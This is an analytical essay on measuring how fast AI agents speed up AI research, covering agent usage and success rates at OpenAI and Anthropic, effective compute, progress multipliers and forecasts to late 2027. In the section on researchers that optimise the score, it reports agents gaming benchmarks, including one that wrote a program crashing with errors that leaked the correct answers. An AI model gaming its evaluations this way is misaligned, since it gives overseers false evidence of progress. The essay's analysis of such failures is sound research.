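OpenAI has published more about what its agents do than about how much they speed up progress. Its first report, *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The view inside OpenAI*, came out in September, and a second, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, followed on 18 November. In mid-August, agents in its research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. By October, agents worked 5.7 workdays per researcher each calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at OpenAI's list prices.

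The agents also succeed more often. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that between March and October they went from completing 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours to completing 46%. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The averages conceal large differences between kinds of work:

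| Kind of work | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference systems | 25% |

These rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and researchers may choose differently as they learn what agents are good at. OpenAI warns that this may explain part of the rise. If researchers mostly stopped delegating tasks that agents fail at, the success rate would go up without any improvement in the models, whereas a shift to harder tasks would make the rate understate the improvement.

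In its September report, OpenAI also found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. Researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but they also had much more compute. OpenAI therefore does not expect overall progress to rise as fast as such counts.

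People still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited all the central ideas in GPT-6 Astra to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on the day of the November report, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one of them credited Codex with key insights. Post-training and safety researchers credited every idea they named to people. These accounts support the view in the AI Futures Model that research taste will limit the acceleration for longer than coding will, though one researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead for long.

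OpenAI's version of the capabilities index shows much less acceleration than Anthropic's. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that it has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year since late 2024. If the two figures are treated as before and after, the index's growth sped up by a factor of 1.17, which would require software growth to rise only from 4× to about 6× a year. The true acceleration may be larger, because the two periods overlap. Most of the rise in agent use also came after May 2026, too late to have much effect on an average that starts in August 2025.

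Naam's scepticism about the feedback loop fits OpenAI's data better than Anthropic's. The newer success rates weaken his argument from failed research tasks, since agents now complete twice as large a share of the two-to-four-hour tasks as in March. But they still fail at more than half of them, and OpenAI's index has not risen anywhere near twice as fast. The measured acceleration is large at Anthropic and small at OpenAI, its closest competitor, which could reflect a real difference in how the two companies use AI or differences between their indices.

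### Anthropic's threshold of two years in one

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* treats it as a warning sign if AI compresses two years of progress into one. The company has to judge whether it has reached that point, and its answer depends on exactly what the factor of 2 means.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but said it was less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

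In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low and found it plausible that they had already crossed the warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and now works at METR, read the later assessment as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

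The data are too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2, or even from 1.6. A larger problem is that a doubling can refer to different quantities. If compute and software each supply half of progress, doubling the pace of software progress makes overall progress only 1.5 times as fast, and software progress must be three times as fast for overall progress to double. The result also depends on whether we count the whole acceleration or only the part caused by AI. Under METR's main estimate, overall progress becomes 1.9 times as fast. If AI causes 80% of the increase, AI alone makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast. For software progress alone, the corresponding figures are 2.8 and 2.4, both above the threshold.

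McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where Anthropic stands in relation to the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Outsiders could check that analysis only if Anthropic said which of these quantities it compares with the threshold and how fast its training compute has grown.

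## How automated research weakens the measure

Hernandez and Brown designed their measure for single networks that people invented, trained once and then tested. At leading AI companies, agents now write much of the code and run many of the experiments, and the finished models work together, use tools and keep notes. These changes create problems in defining the compute efficiency gain, measuring it and drawing conclusions from it.

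Most of these problems begin before full automation. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research would call AI research fully automated if a company could remove all but five or ten people from the work and, after a short adjustment, progress would slow by less than 5%. OpenAI has not reached that point, and its researchers still credit people with nearly all their central ideas.

### Problems of definition

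#### When the old method can't reach the new capability

Effective compute, as usually defined, assumes that the old method could match any new one with enough computation. But some methods level off before they match the new one, as Khatri and colleagues' weaker reinforcement learning recipes appeared to do. In those cases, the efficiency gain has no finite value.

Automated researchers could weaken the measure more drastically by finding a new paradigm, a kind of AI that learns in a fundamentally different way. Davidson and Houlden forecast that AI progress over a year could become more than 10 times as fast, but not 30 times as fast without a major paradigm shift. They wrote that one such shift might bring enormous progress without much growth in effective compute.

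A reader objected in the comments that this was impossible by definition, because effective compute is the compute the old methods would have needed, so it rises whenever capabilities do. The reader wondered whether the forecasters meant that this amount was infinite. Davidson replied that effective compute might grow by more than ten orders of magnitude when measured against the old paradigm, while efficiency within the new paradigm hardly improved. In his example, each doubling of compute in the new paradigm adds as much capability as a thousandfold increase does today.

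With those numbers, a 10-billion-fold gain in the old paradigm is equivalent to a tenfold gain in the new one. The old gain consists of 3.3 thousandfold steps, and each step corresponds to a doubling in the new paradigm.

The definition covers a new method that is 10 billion times more efficient than the old one, provided the old method would eventually reach the same performance. The largest current runs use about 10^26 FLOP, so the old method would need about 10^36 FLOP to match the new method at that scale. Nobody can do a run that large, so the factor of 10 billion would have to be extrapolated across ten powers of ten.

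The gain becomes a guess well before it becomes infinite. Suppose an old method solves 20% of a set of problems after training with 10^24 FLOP and could never solve more than 60%. Each tenfold increase in compute halves the remaining distance to that ceiling, so the method solves 40% with 10^25 FLOP and 50% with 10^26. A new method also trains with 10^24 FLOP. Its gain depends on its score and on exactly where the old ceiling lies:

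| Score of the new method | Gain if the old ceiling is 60% | Gain if the old ceiling is 62% |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1,000× | 380× |
| 59% | 210,000× | 6,400× |
| 61% | No finite value | 250,000× |

With a ceiling of 62%, the old method would score 41% instead of 40% at 10^25 FLOP, and 51.5% instead of 50% at 10^26. Differences this small are easy to miss in a noisy test, so the available runs might not show whether the last gain is 250,000× or infinite.

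The best remedy is to compare each method with its direct predecessor only at scores both can reach, and to publish that range of scores with the gain. This gives a finite number but leaves out the scores that only the new method can reach, which may be the most important part of the advance. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite case, in which scoring 50% on a benchmark gets cheaper every year while the best achievable score stays at 75%. Reports must therefore give each method's best score alongside the gain at a shared score.

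Forecasters can also measure progress without reference to the old method, by counting years of progress at the pace of, say, 2020 to 2025. Davidson and Houlden report their results this way. This avoids infinite ratios, but it requires knowing how fast people were progressing before AI helped them.

#### Which computation counts

The usual measure of software efficiency compares final training runs, which use only a small part of a company's research compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with the rest going to experiments and other training that did not directly shape a released model. Other researchers have found similar proportions at Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of openly documented models.

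Automated research can move compute out of the final run, as agents carry out more experiments, write training data and use compute themselves. Imagine a developer who reaches the same capability twice, first with old methods and later with methods that AI agents helped to find:

| Use of compute | Old methods | New methods |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 80 | 8 |
| Experiments | 18 | 22 |
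| AI-made training data | 2 | 10 |
| Running research agents | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

The gain is 80 ÷ 8 = 10× on the final run and 100 ÷ 50 = 2× on all compute. The difference would be larger with OpenAI's 2024 proportions, which were 10 units for the final run and 90 for other compute. If the final run shrank to 1 unit and the rest stayed the same, the gain would be 10× on the final run but only 1.1× on the total.

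The final run's compute is a valid measure alongside the total. In the growth equation, experiment compute is an input to research and software efficiency is the output, so subtracting the experiments from the output would count them twice. A discovery can also improve many later models, so attributing all the experiments to one model overstates the compute it needed, much as attributing all of a teacher model's training compute to one student does. Data generation is different, because the final run depends directly on the data.

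The 10× therefore describes the training recipe, and the 2× describes the total compute this developer used to find the recipe and run it. Anyone trying to limit the spread of a capability needs both figures. Barnett points out that restricting compute may slow the discovery of new algorithms. In the example, a group with 10 units of compute could copy the final run if it had the recipe and the data, but it could not have developed the recipe and data itself.

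This shift has probably begun, but outsiders can't tell how large it is. The economists found no public data on how much of AI companies' research spending goes on running models. The share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding grew 100-fold, so it must have started at 1% or less, but it could have ended anywhere from almost none to nearly all of the compute.

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies publish how they divide compute among training, experiments, evaluation, internal agents and customers. Growth alone would increase the compute used for both internal agents and customers, so Chan and colleagues would compare the two. Companies probably have most of these figures already, because they need them for planning. But the figures would be useful to competitors, and many developers stopped disclosing even their pre-training compute in 2024.

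#### Teams of agents

Training compute is a property of a model, but users increasingly work with a system, which can include several models, tools, stored notes and the software that connects them, which engineers call a harness. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) describes an "ultra" mode in which GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's top model at the time, delegates parts of a task to other models. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 can also write small programs that operate its tools and discard unneeded intermediate results.

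Suppose an older and a newer model took the same training compute, and a tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points to an index. Evaluators test each model alone and then as part of a team of agents:

| Model | Score alone | Score in the team |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 40 | 45 |
| Newer | 50 | 70 |

Comparing the two models working alone gives a gain of 10×. Comparing them in the same team gives a gain of 25 points, or about 320×. Comparing the new team with the old model working alone, as evaluators might if they test each product in the form its developer released, gives a gain of 1,000×. None of these figures includes the extra inference compute the team uses.

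AI already helps to improve the parts of AI systems outside the model. OpenAI says it made GPT-5.6 more efficient partly by improving how the harness handles long contexts, tools and repeated work, and by speeding up inference. It credits GPT-5.6 Sol with making several of these improvements autonomously. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that Sol was 54% more token-efficient on agentic coding tasks, a saving that a measure based on training compute does not count.

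Memory adds another difficulty. A system that keeps useful notes may do better in its tenth week on a project than in its first, with no further training. Its score then depends on how long it has been at work, which the usual definition does not take into account.

Evaluators can correct for much of this by giving both models the same tools, number of agents, starting notes and inference budget. But the comparison works only if the older model can use the system. GPT-3 can take in only a few pages of text at once, so it could not use tool results and notes to keep track of a long project. No amount of extra training with GPT-3's original recipe would change that limit, so the efficiency gain would again be undefined.

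### Problems of measurement

#### No human-only comparison

The AI R&D progress multiplier depends on how fast a company would progress without AI, which is getting harder to estimate. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff copied short pieces of code from early chatbots into their editors. Its agents can now write and edit whole files. A team that has organised its work around agents would probably struggle without them, at least at first. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers could lose their detailed knowledge of the code if they stop working on it directly.

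Taking AI away from such a team would therefore exaggerate how much AI helps. It would also measure something different from a comparison with a company that had never used AI. Suppose a company with AI improves its software three times as fast as one without, and its software is now ten times as efficient. With Davidson and Houlden's central values, a tenfold gain makes further progress about 1.8 times slower for the same effort, because researchers have used up the easier ideas. If the leading company gave up AI today, its staff would therefore progress little more than half as fast as the other company's. The multiplier from AI is 3 when the leading company is compared with the one that never had AI, but more than 5 (3 × 1.8) when it is compared with its own staff working without AI.

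Counting the improvements AI finds is also misleading if they are the easy ones. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. They wanted to measure what agents contribute if, as several observers have said, agents pick only the low-hanging fruit. Suppose agents find 80 of the 100 improvements a company makes in a year. If all the improvements were equally hard, people would need only a fifth of the time to find the remaining 20, a speed-up of 5×. But if the 80 were easy and would have taken people only a tenth of their time, people would still need the other nine-tenths, a speed-up of about 1.1×.

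Surveys and trials also become harder to compare from year to year. Chan and colleagues note that people may not report time savings on a task once they no longer think of it as their job, and may expect more from AI as they get used to it. Both effects would make the reported benefit too low. In trials, participants differ in skill, and human performance is harder to reproduce than AI performance.

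Greenblatt gives an example of how a mistake in the baseline carries over into a forecast. Suppose AI systems advance during 2027 from the level of a median employee at an AI company to that of its best few researchers. If AI tripled the pace of progress that year, the advance took three years' worth of progress at the old pace. A forecaster who expects five years' worth of progress at the old pace in 2028 should therefore predict an advance 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7, times as large as the one in 2027. A forecaster who overlooks the 2027 acceleration will predict an advance five times as large.

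A company can partly avoid this by comparing recent progress with earlier progress, as METR did at Anthropic, but the comparison does not show how much of the change comes from AI. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), consider the most uncertain link in their model to be how AI capabilities affect the pace of algorithmic progress.

Automation makes it easier to test how AI would do without people, the reverse of testing how people would do without AI. Chan and colleagues propose giving the same tasks to people, to AI systems and to mixed teams. Once mixed teams do no better than AI alone on realistic research, people are adding little. This comparison would show how close a company is to full automation, but it would not give a progress multiplier.

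Researchers can also still compare AI and human judgement directly. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its researchers, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Such comparisons are useful only while people still make decisions without first seeing an AI's suggestion.

#### Tests that last for months

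Faster progress also shortens the useful life of each benchmark. Suppose a benchmark can distinguish between models over a hundredfold range of effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the best models go from almost no points to almost full marks in two years. If automated research makes progress three times as fast, this takes eight months.

A capabilities index can connect an old benchmark to a new one only through models that score in the middle range on both. If developers release a major model every six months, an eight-month window may contain only one or two. This is already a problem in some fields. According to Chan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, so those tests could not measure how much better its successors were. Evaluators can prepare harder tests in advance, but they have to guess which abilities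 will still separate models when they need the tests.

### Problems of interpretation

#### Researchers that optimise the score

An automated researcher needs a way to tell good changes from bad ones, usually a score. This encourages cheating, such as the shortcuts that METR's agents took in the NanoGPT speedrun. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a blog post, describes an agent that wrote a program designed to crash with error messages that revealed the correct answers. The post adds that stronger models cheat more often and more subtly. This account is second-hand, so it is weak evidence of a trend.

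Optimising for a benchmark without cheating may distort the measure more than cheating does, because it is harder to detect. Automated researchers can make real improvements on what the benchmark covers while improving much less elsewhere. A fixed amount of tuning to the benchmark raises scores only once, but if automated researchers kept getting better at this tuning, the measure would overstate progress by more each year.

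If efficiency grew tenfold a year on the benchmarks but only fivefold on the work that users care about, the benchmarks would overstate the useful gain by a factor of eight after three years (1,000× against 125×). The estimated returns to research, r, would also be too high, by a factor of ln 10 ÷ ln 5, or about 1.4. That error could move an estimate of the feedback loop from below the threshold for acceleration to above it.

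Narrow progress on benchmarks can still speed up AI research. The economists expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making inference more efficient, and to help less with designing new architectures. They add that narrow progress could spread to many other fields if agents trying to raise a benchmark score discovered, for instance, an algorithm that lets models learn efficiently while in use.

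Evidence from outside AI companies is hard to interpret. In a survey of over 5,000 executives that the economists cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. This could mean that models had improved mainly on benchmarks, or that firms were slow to adopt useful models.

A better check is to keep some tests secret from developers and their agents and see whether efficiency grows more slowly on them than on public tests. Ho and colleagues made a similar comparison between benchmarks that developers had advertised and those they hadn't, but their result could have been due to chance. Even secret tests can't show the whole problem if they contain the same kinds of easily checked tasks as the public ones.

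#### Better methods that have to wait for chips

Automated research can also produce improvements that don't show up in measured efficiency until later. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with a deliberately extreme model, in which

capability = min(A, T) × T.

A is the quality of the best known algorithms, and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. The usual calculation of efficiency, capability divided by compute, gives min(A, T), the smaller of the two, instead of A.

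| Stage | Algorithms (A) | Compute (T) | Capability | Measured efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 100 | 8,000 | 80 |
| Agents improve the algorithms tenfold | 800 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| The company buys more chips | 800 | 800 | 640,000 | 800 |

The agents make the algorithms ten times better, but measured efficiency at first rises by only a quarter. It then rises eightfold without any new discoveries. Real innovations are less extreme, but those whose gain grows with compute behave somewhat like this. Human researchers can cause the same delay between a discovery and its measured effect. The delay is likely to matter more as research becomes automated, because a company can start thousands of agents much faster than it can build a data centre. Researchers can notice such improvements early by testing each new method at several sizes to see whether its advantage grows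 with size.

#### Copies, speed or intelligence

Even when an efficiency gain is measured correctly, its effect on research depends on how the company uses it. Greenblatt's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* distinguishes between running more copies of a model, making each copy faster and making each copy more intelligent, which affect research differently.

Under the Chinchilla rule, for example, a developer who needs a tenth of the training compute for the same capability can shrink both the model and its dataset by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The same chips can then run 3.2 times as many copies of the model, or perhaps the same number 3.2 times as fast. Alternatively, the developer can keep the training compute and model size the same and get a more capable model.

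| Use of a tenfold gain | Copies | Speed | Intelligence | Pace of software research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More copies | 3.2× | Unchanged | Unchanged | 1.4× |
| More speed | Unchanged | Up to 3.2× | Unchanged | Up to 1.8× |
| More intelligence | Unchanged | Unchanged | Equivalent to 10× training compute | 2.0× to 3.8× |

The last column uses Davidson and Houlden's exponents, 0.3 for the number of researchers and 0.5 for their speed, with experiment compute held constant. The range for intelligence is based on estimates the economists cite for how far developers can trade training compute for inference compute. These estimates imply that the 15 index points from a tenfold increase in effective compute are worth as much as having 9 to 90 times as many copies. The economists warn that the estimates are out of date and combine studies of different tasks and models. So although intelligence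 may be the best use of the gain, the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

Greenblatt's combination of more copies, more speed and more ability exceeds every row of the table. In the simple case, his threefold increase in copies alone would use up the whole gain, so his combination also requires some other reduction in the compute needed for inference. Such a reduction is possible, but it is not part of a tenfold gain in training efficiency.

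He also tried to estimate how much intelligence a tenfold increase in effective compute buys, in standard deviations of human ability within a profession. His comparisons disagree:

| Comparison | Standard deviations per tenfold increase |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams for people | About 1 |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 on programming and mathematics contests | About 1 |
| AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the game of Go | 2 to 4 |
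| Human brain size and IQ | 2 to 6 |

Greenblatt settles on about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in effective compute because he gives most weight to language models. His median guess is that effective compute would grow a millionfold in the first year after full automation, which would add about 7 standard deviations at that rate. At 6 standard deviations for each tenfold increase, the same growth would add 36, far beyond any range in which the human scale has a clear meaning.

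Higher ability also matters more in some fields than in others. Greenblatt thinks the best researchers at an AI company are much more productive than the median, so he expects further improvements in ability to keep increasing productivity in AI research for a while. In other fields, a system far better than the best person might achieve little more than that person.

With his combination, the millionfold increase turns 20,000 AI researchers working at 50 times human speed into about 20 million far more able ones working at 200 times human speed. In the simple case, a developer who used the same increase only to shrink the model would get 1,000 times as many copies, with no gain in intelligence.

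## What can still be measured near the end of 2027

The end of 2027 matters because *AI 2027* places the whole step from automated coding to superintelligence within that year. In the companion forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and estimate what would follow.

| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Median forecast (80% interval) | Time people would need to reach the next milestone without AI (80% interval) |
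|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | Assumed | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of no gap |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 19 years (2.3 to 380) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher, vastly better than the best person at AI research | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) |
| Superintelligence, vastly better than the best person at every cognitive task | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | – |

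The medians in the last column add up to 118 years of human research, which the scenario fits into nine months. The forecast assumes no growth in training compute, so the entire advance would come from better software. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

### Compute efficiency and data efficiency

*AI 2027* also compares AI with the human brain. In its scenario, automated researchers narrow the gap in learning by autumn 2027, until an AI is only about 4,000 times less compute-efficient than a brain. A reader mistook this for a statement about data efficiency, which is how few examples a learner needs. One author replied that they had meant to give data efficiency but used compute efficiency because they had trouble settling on a good definition. In their story, AI systems begin 2027 about as data-efficient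 as they were in 2025 and become more data-efficient than humans by the end of the year.

The comparison is difficult because there is no agreed way to count examples across different kinds of learner. A child takes in years of continuous sight and sound, a language model reads tokens, and an agent can practise one task a million times in a simulator. Compute has a unit, but comparing it still depends on a guess about how much the brain uses to learn. If a lifetime of human learning takes 10^24 FLOP, the AI in the story needs 4×10^27. If the brain's figure is instead 10^23 or 10^25, the same AI is 40,000 or 400 times less efficient than a human.

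### How far automation may have gone

When Kokotajlo and Lifland graded the scenario in early 2026, they found that events had moved about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, progress by December 2027, 32 months after publication, would match what the scenario describes for January 2027, and the superhuman coder would arrive around March 2028. This simple projection leaves out any later acceleration from AI.

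A post on the blog Second Thoughts took their grade for AI's effect on research speed to mean that the speed-up was only 17% of what they had predicted. Lifland replied that the figure described the pace of progress, which he put at 17% slower than predicted. Kokotajlo explained that they had mainly lowered their estimate of what the speed-up had been in early 2025, and that it had since grown about as fast as they expected. So even the people who defined the AI R&D progress multiplier revised their estimate of its value at the start of their own forecast.

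Benjamin Todd, who founded the organisation 80,000 Hours, made a faster forecast by extrapolating from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. The index runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy), according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. In a post that thezvi quotes, Todd projected that Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that near-full automation was plausible by the end of that year.

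Even a straight line through the two figures gives about 50% in February 2027 and 93% in December. An S-shaped curve, which is common when a new technology spreads, would pass 90% by February. But with 93% at AL4, people would still supervise nearly everything, and Claude had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured. The remaining tasks may also be the hardest. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such ratings and that using AI to assess AI's work carries risks.

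Other people at the leading companies expect full automation somewhat later. OpenAI's target for an AI researcher that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment" is March 2028, according to The Indian Express. In The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, Jack Clark puts the chance that an AI system can train a more powerful successor with no human involved at 30% by 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028.

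Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, expects much slower progress. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real research tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes a correction for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Projections from benchmarks give tasks 33 and 41 times as long, and the original scenario overestimates the length by a factor of more than 100. He says the gap is growing.

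Naam cites a rule of thumb from other observers that about five points on Epoch AI's capabilities index correspond to a doubling in the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. If the index keeps rising by 14 points a year and real tasks follow the same rule, the 16 minutes would become about two hours by December 2027. At twice that pace, they would become about 18 hours. Naam thinks AI has improved more slowly on real tasks than the rule implies, so even two hours may be too high. Agents that reliably finish two-hour tasks could do much of the work under human direction, but could hardly run a research programme.

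Slower forecasts have had a poor record recently. Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi, but METR estimated that the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled. METR also saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the following 12 months, though Infobae reports that METR had changed its mind several times and was not confident.

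Companies may also slow down on purpose. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic has postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable. The blogger objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either commitment. All the forecasts above assume that no rule or agreement holds the research back for long.

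### Three cases for December 2027

Since the forecasts disagree so widely, it is more useful to ask what the measures would mean at different degrees of automation.

| Quantity | AI assists human researchers | AI does most research under human direction | AI runs the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to match a past capability | Defined; outsiders can estimate it; useful for tracking who can catch up | Defined if the count covers AI-made data; useful, but quickly out of date | Still defined and measurable; says little about the frontier |
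| Gain at the frontier | Defined against a recent method; developers can measure it; the best guide to research output | Defined over short periods; informative only with secret tests | May have no finite value after a change of paradigm |
| Effective compute since a distant reference method | Defined for older tests only; a rough order of magnitude | Undefined for many systems that use tools and notes | Mostly undefined, and uninformative |
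| AI R&D progress multiplier | Defined; measurable to within a factor of about two; informative | Measurable only against the pace of earlier years | Defined on paper; nobody can measure it |

#### AI assists human researchers

This case resembles the situation at Anthropic and OpenAI in autumn 2026. People choose the research questions, so the usual assumptions mostly hold. A developer can train models with last year's recipe and this year's and compare them, and outsiders can use models whose compute is public to track the decline in compute needed to reach older capabilities.

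A much older reference method is already of little use. The comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b gave a gain of 2× to 5× a year. If that rate continued until December 2027, seven and a half years after GPT-3, the total gain would be between about 180-fold and 175,000-fold. That range is too wide to forecast with, and a model built with GPT-3's recipe might not be able to do the newer tasks at all.

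The multiplier is still informative in this case, but companies have begun to mix measurement with prediction. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic says it has met its threshold for doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, says that this model has probably not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Still, expected and observed multipliers should not go into the same series.

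#### AI does most research under human direction

In May 2026, METR criticised Anthropic's risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. This would happen in the second case, in which a company might get most of its results from agents while people choose the goals and approve large experiments.

Catch-up progress remains fairly easy to measure, but the total has to include the compute that agents use to write training data. It would also need updating every few months. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, a January figure for the compute needed to reach a given capability is about three times too high by July.

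To measure the gain at the frontier, a developer would have to keep some tests secret from its research agents and report its total compute as well as the compute used in the final run. The gain from one model to the next would then probably still be the best measure of what research had achieved.

The multiplier changes most in this case, because few teams could still work without AI for comparison. A more practical experiment would give some teams the newest agents and others the agents of a year earlier. If the first group progressed twice as fast, the newest agents would have a multiplier of 2 over the older ones. This would measure how fast AI's contribution is growing, without an estimate of how a company would perform with no AI. Anthropic's 14-day rule can't provide this comparison, because two weeks is too short to see a difference in the pace of research.

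#### AI runs the research

Catch-up progress remains the easiest kind to measure, even near the end of 2027. Anyone can keep an old test and measure how little compute a new method needs to pass it. Automated researchers would make these trials cheaper by doing all the work, though the trials would still need chips. Governments would still need the results, but would learn little from them about the most capable systems, which might pass every old test.

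The gain at the frontier remains meaningful until the agents discover a new paradigm that the old method can't match. People may also struggle to write or mark hard test questions in fields where AI knows more than they do, although they can check a mathematical proof with a computer.

The multiplier becomes almost meaningless as a measurement. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for how long people would need to get from a superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence runs from 2.4 years to a million years. The multiplier for a past step is the time people would have needed divided by the time the step actually took, so it is just as uncertain.

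A high multiplier also no longer implies fast growth in efficiency, because that growth depends on how fast people working alone would raise efficiency. The two later steps in their forecast take people a median of 114 years. If people tripled efficiency in every one of those years, it would rise by about 54 powers of ten, far more than the limit of 6 to 16 in Forethought's forecast, so progress in those years must be much slower than in recent ones. If people working alone would by then raise efficiency by 0.1% a year, a multiplier of 2,000 would make it grow about sevenfold a year (1.001^2000). If they would raise it by 1% a year, the same multiplier would make it grow about 400-million-fold a year.

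### Retraining old methods at larger scale

The most direct way to keep measuring software efficiency is to retrain an old method. A developer stores last year's code, data and settings, then trains the old and current methods at several sizes. Three runs of 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP use 1.1×10^25 FLOP in total, or 11% of a frontier run of 10^26 FLOP. If final training runs use only a tenth of research compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024 according to one estimate, this is about 1% of research compute.

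However, these runs do not reach the frontier. If the new recipe is ten times as efficient, the old one needs 10^25 FLOP to match a new run of 10^24 FLOP, and that new run is only a hundredth the size of the largest run. The developer must either extrapolate across two orders of magnitude or pay for a larger run whose model nobody will use. To compare the recipes at 10^26 FLOP, it would have to train the old one with 10^27 FLOP.

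Chan and colleagues suggest saving money by focusing on post-training. Both versions can then start from the same pre-trained model, but the comparison leaves out any progress in pre-training. Outsiders can run such comparisons with published recipes, as Patel and Han did, but only at small sizes. For the leading models, only the companies have the old recipes and datasets. A company that wants to make this comparison in December 2027 should store its current recipe now.

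### Linking short periods

Software efficiency could be measured the way statistics offices measure price changes over long periods. Some goods, such as smartphones, did not exist in 1970, so the offices compare the goods on sale in neighbouring years and multiply the changes. If the 2026 recipe is four times as efficient as the 2025 one, and the 2027 recipe is five times as efficient as the 2026 one, the chained gain is 4 × 5 = 20. Nobody has to train a model with the 2025 recipe to the 2027 level. The set of tests can also change over time, provided each neighbouring pair of recipes is compared on the same tests.

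When gains are multiplied together, their errors multiply too. Suppose a company measures a gain each quarter for two years, and each measurement is typically off by 20% in either direction. If the errors are independent, the total gain is typically off by a factor of about 1.7. If every measurement is 20% too high, perhaps because of tuning to the tests, the total is too high by a factor of 1.2^8, or about 4.3.

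Scale-dependent innovations cause a different problem. Suppose method B is five times as efficient as method A in a run of 10^24 FLOP, and this gain grows as the square root of compute. A year later, the developer uses 10^26 FLOP to train method C, which is four times as efficient as B at every size. Chaining the two gains gives 5 × 4 = 20. In a direct comparison, B would need 4×10^26 FLOP to match C. At that size, B's gain over A is 5 × √400 = 100, so C's gain over A is 4 × 100 = 400.

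Both answers are correct. The 20 counts each discovery at its value when the developer adopted it, and the 400 also includes the value B gained from larger runs. The 20 is therefore the better measure of what research produced, while the 400 measures effective compute relative to method A.

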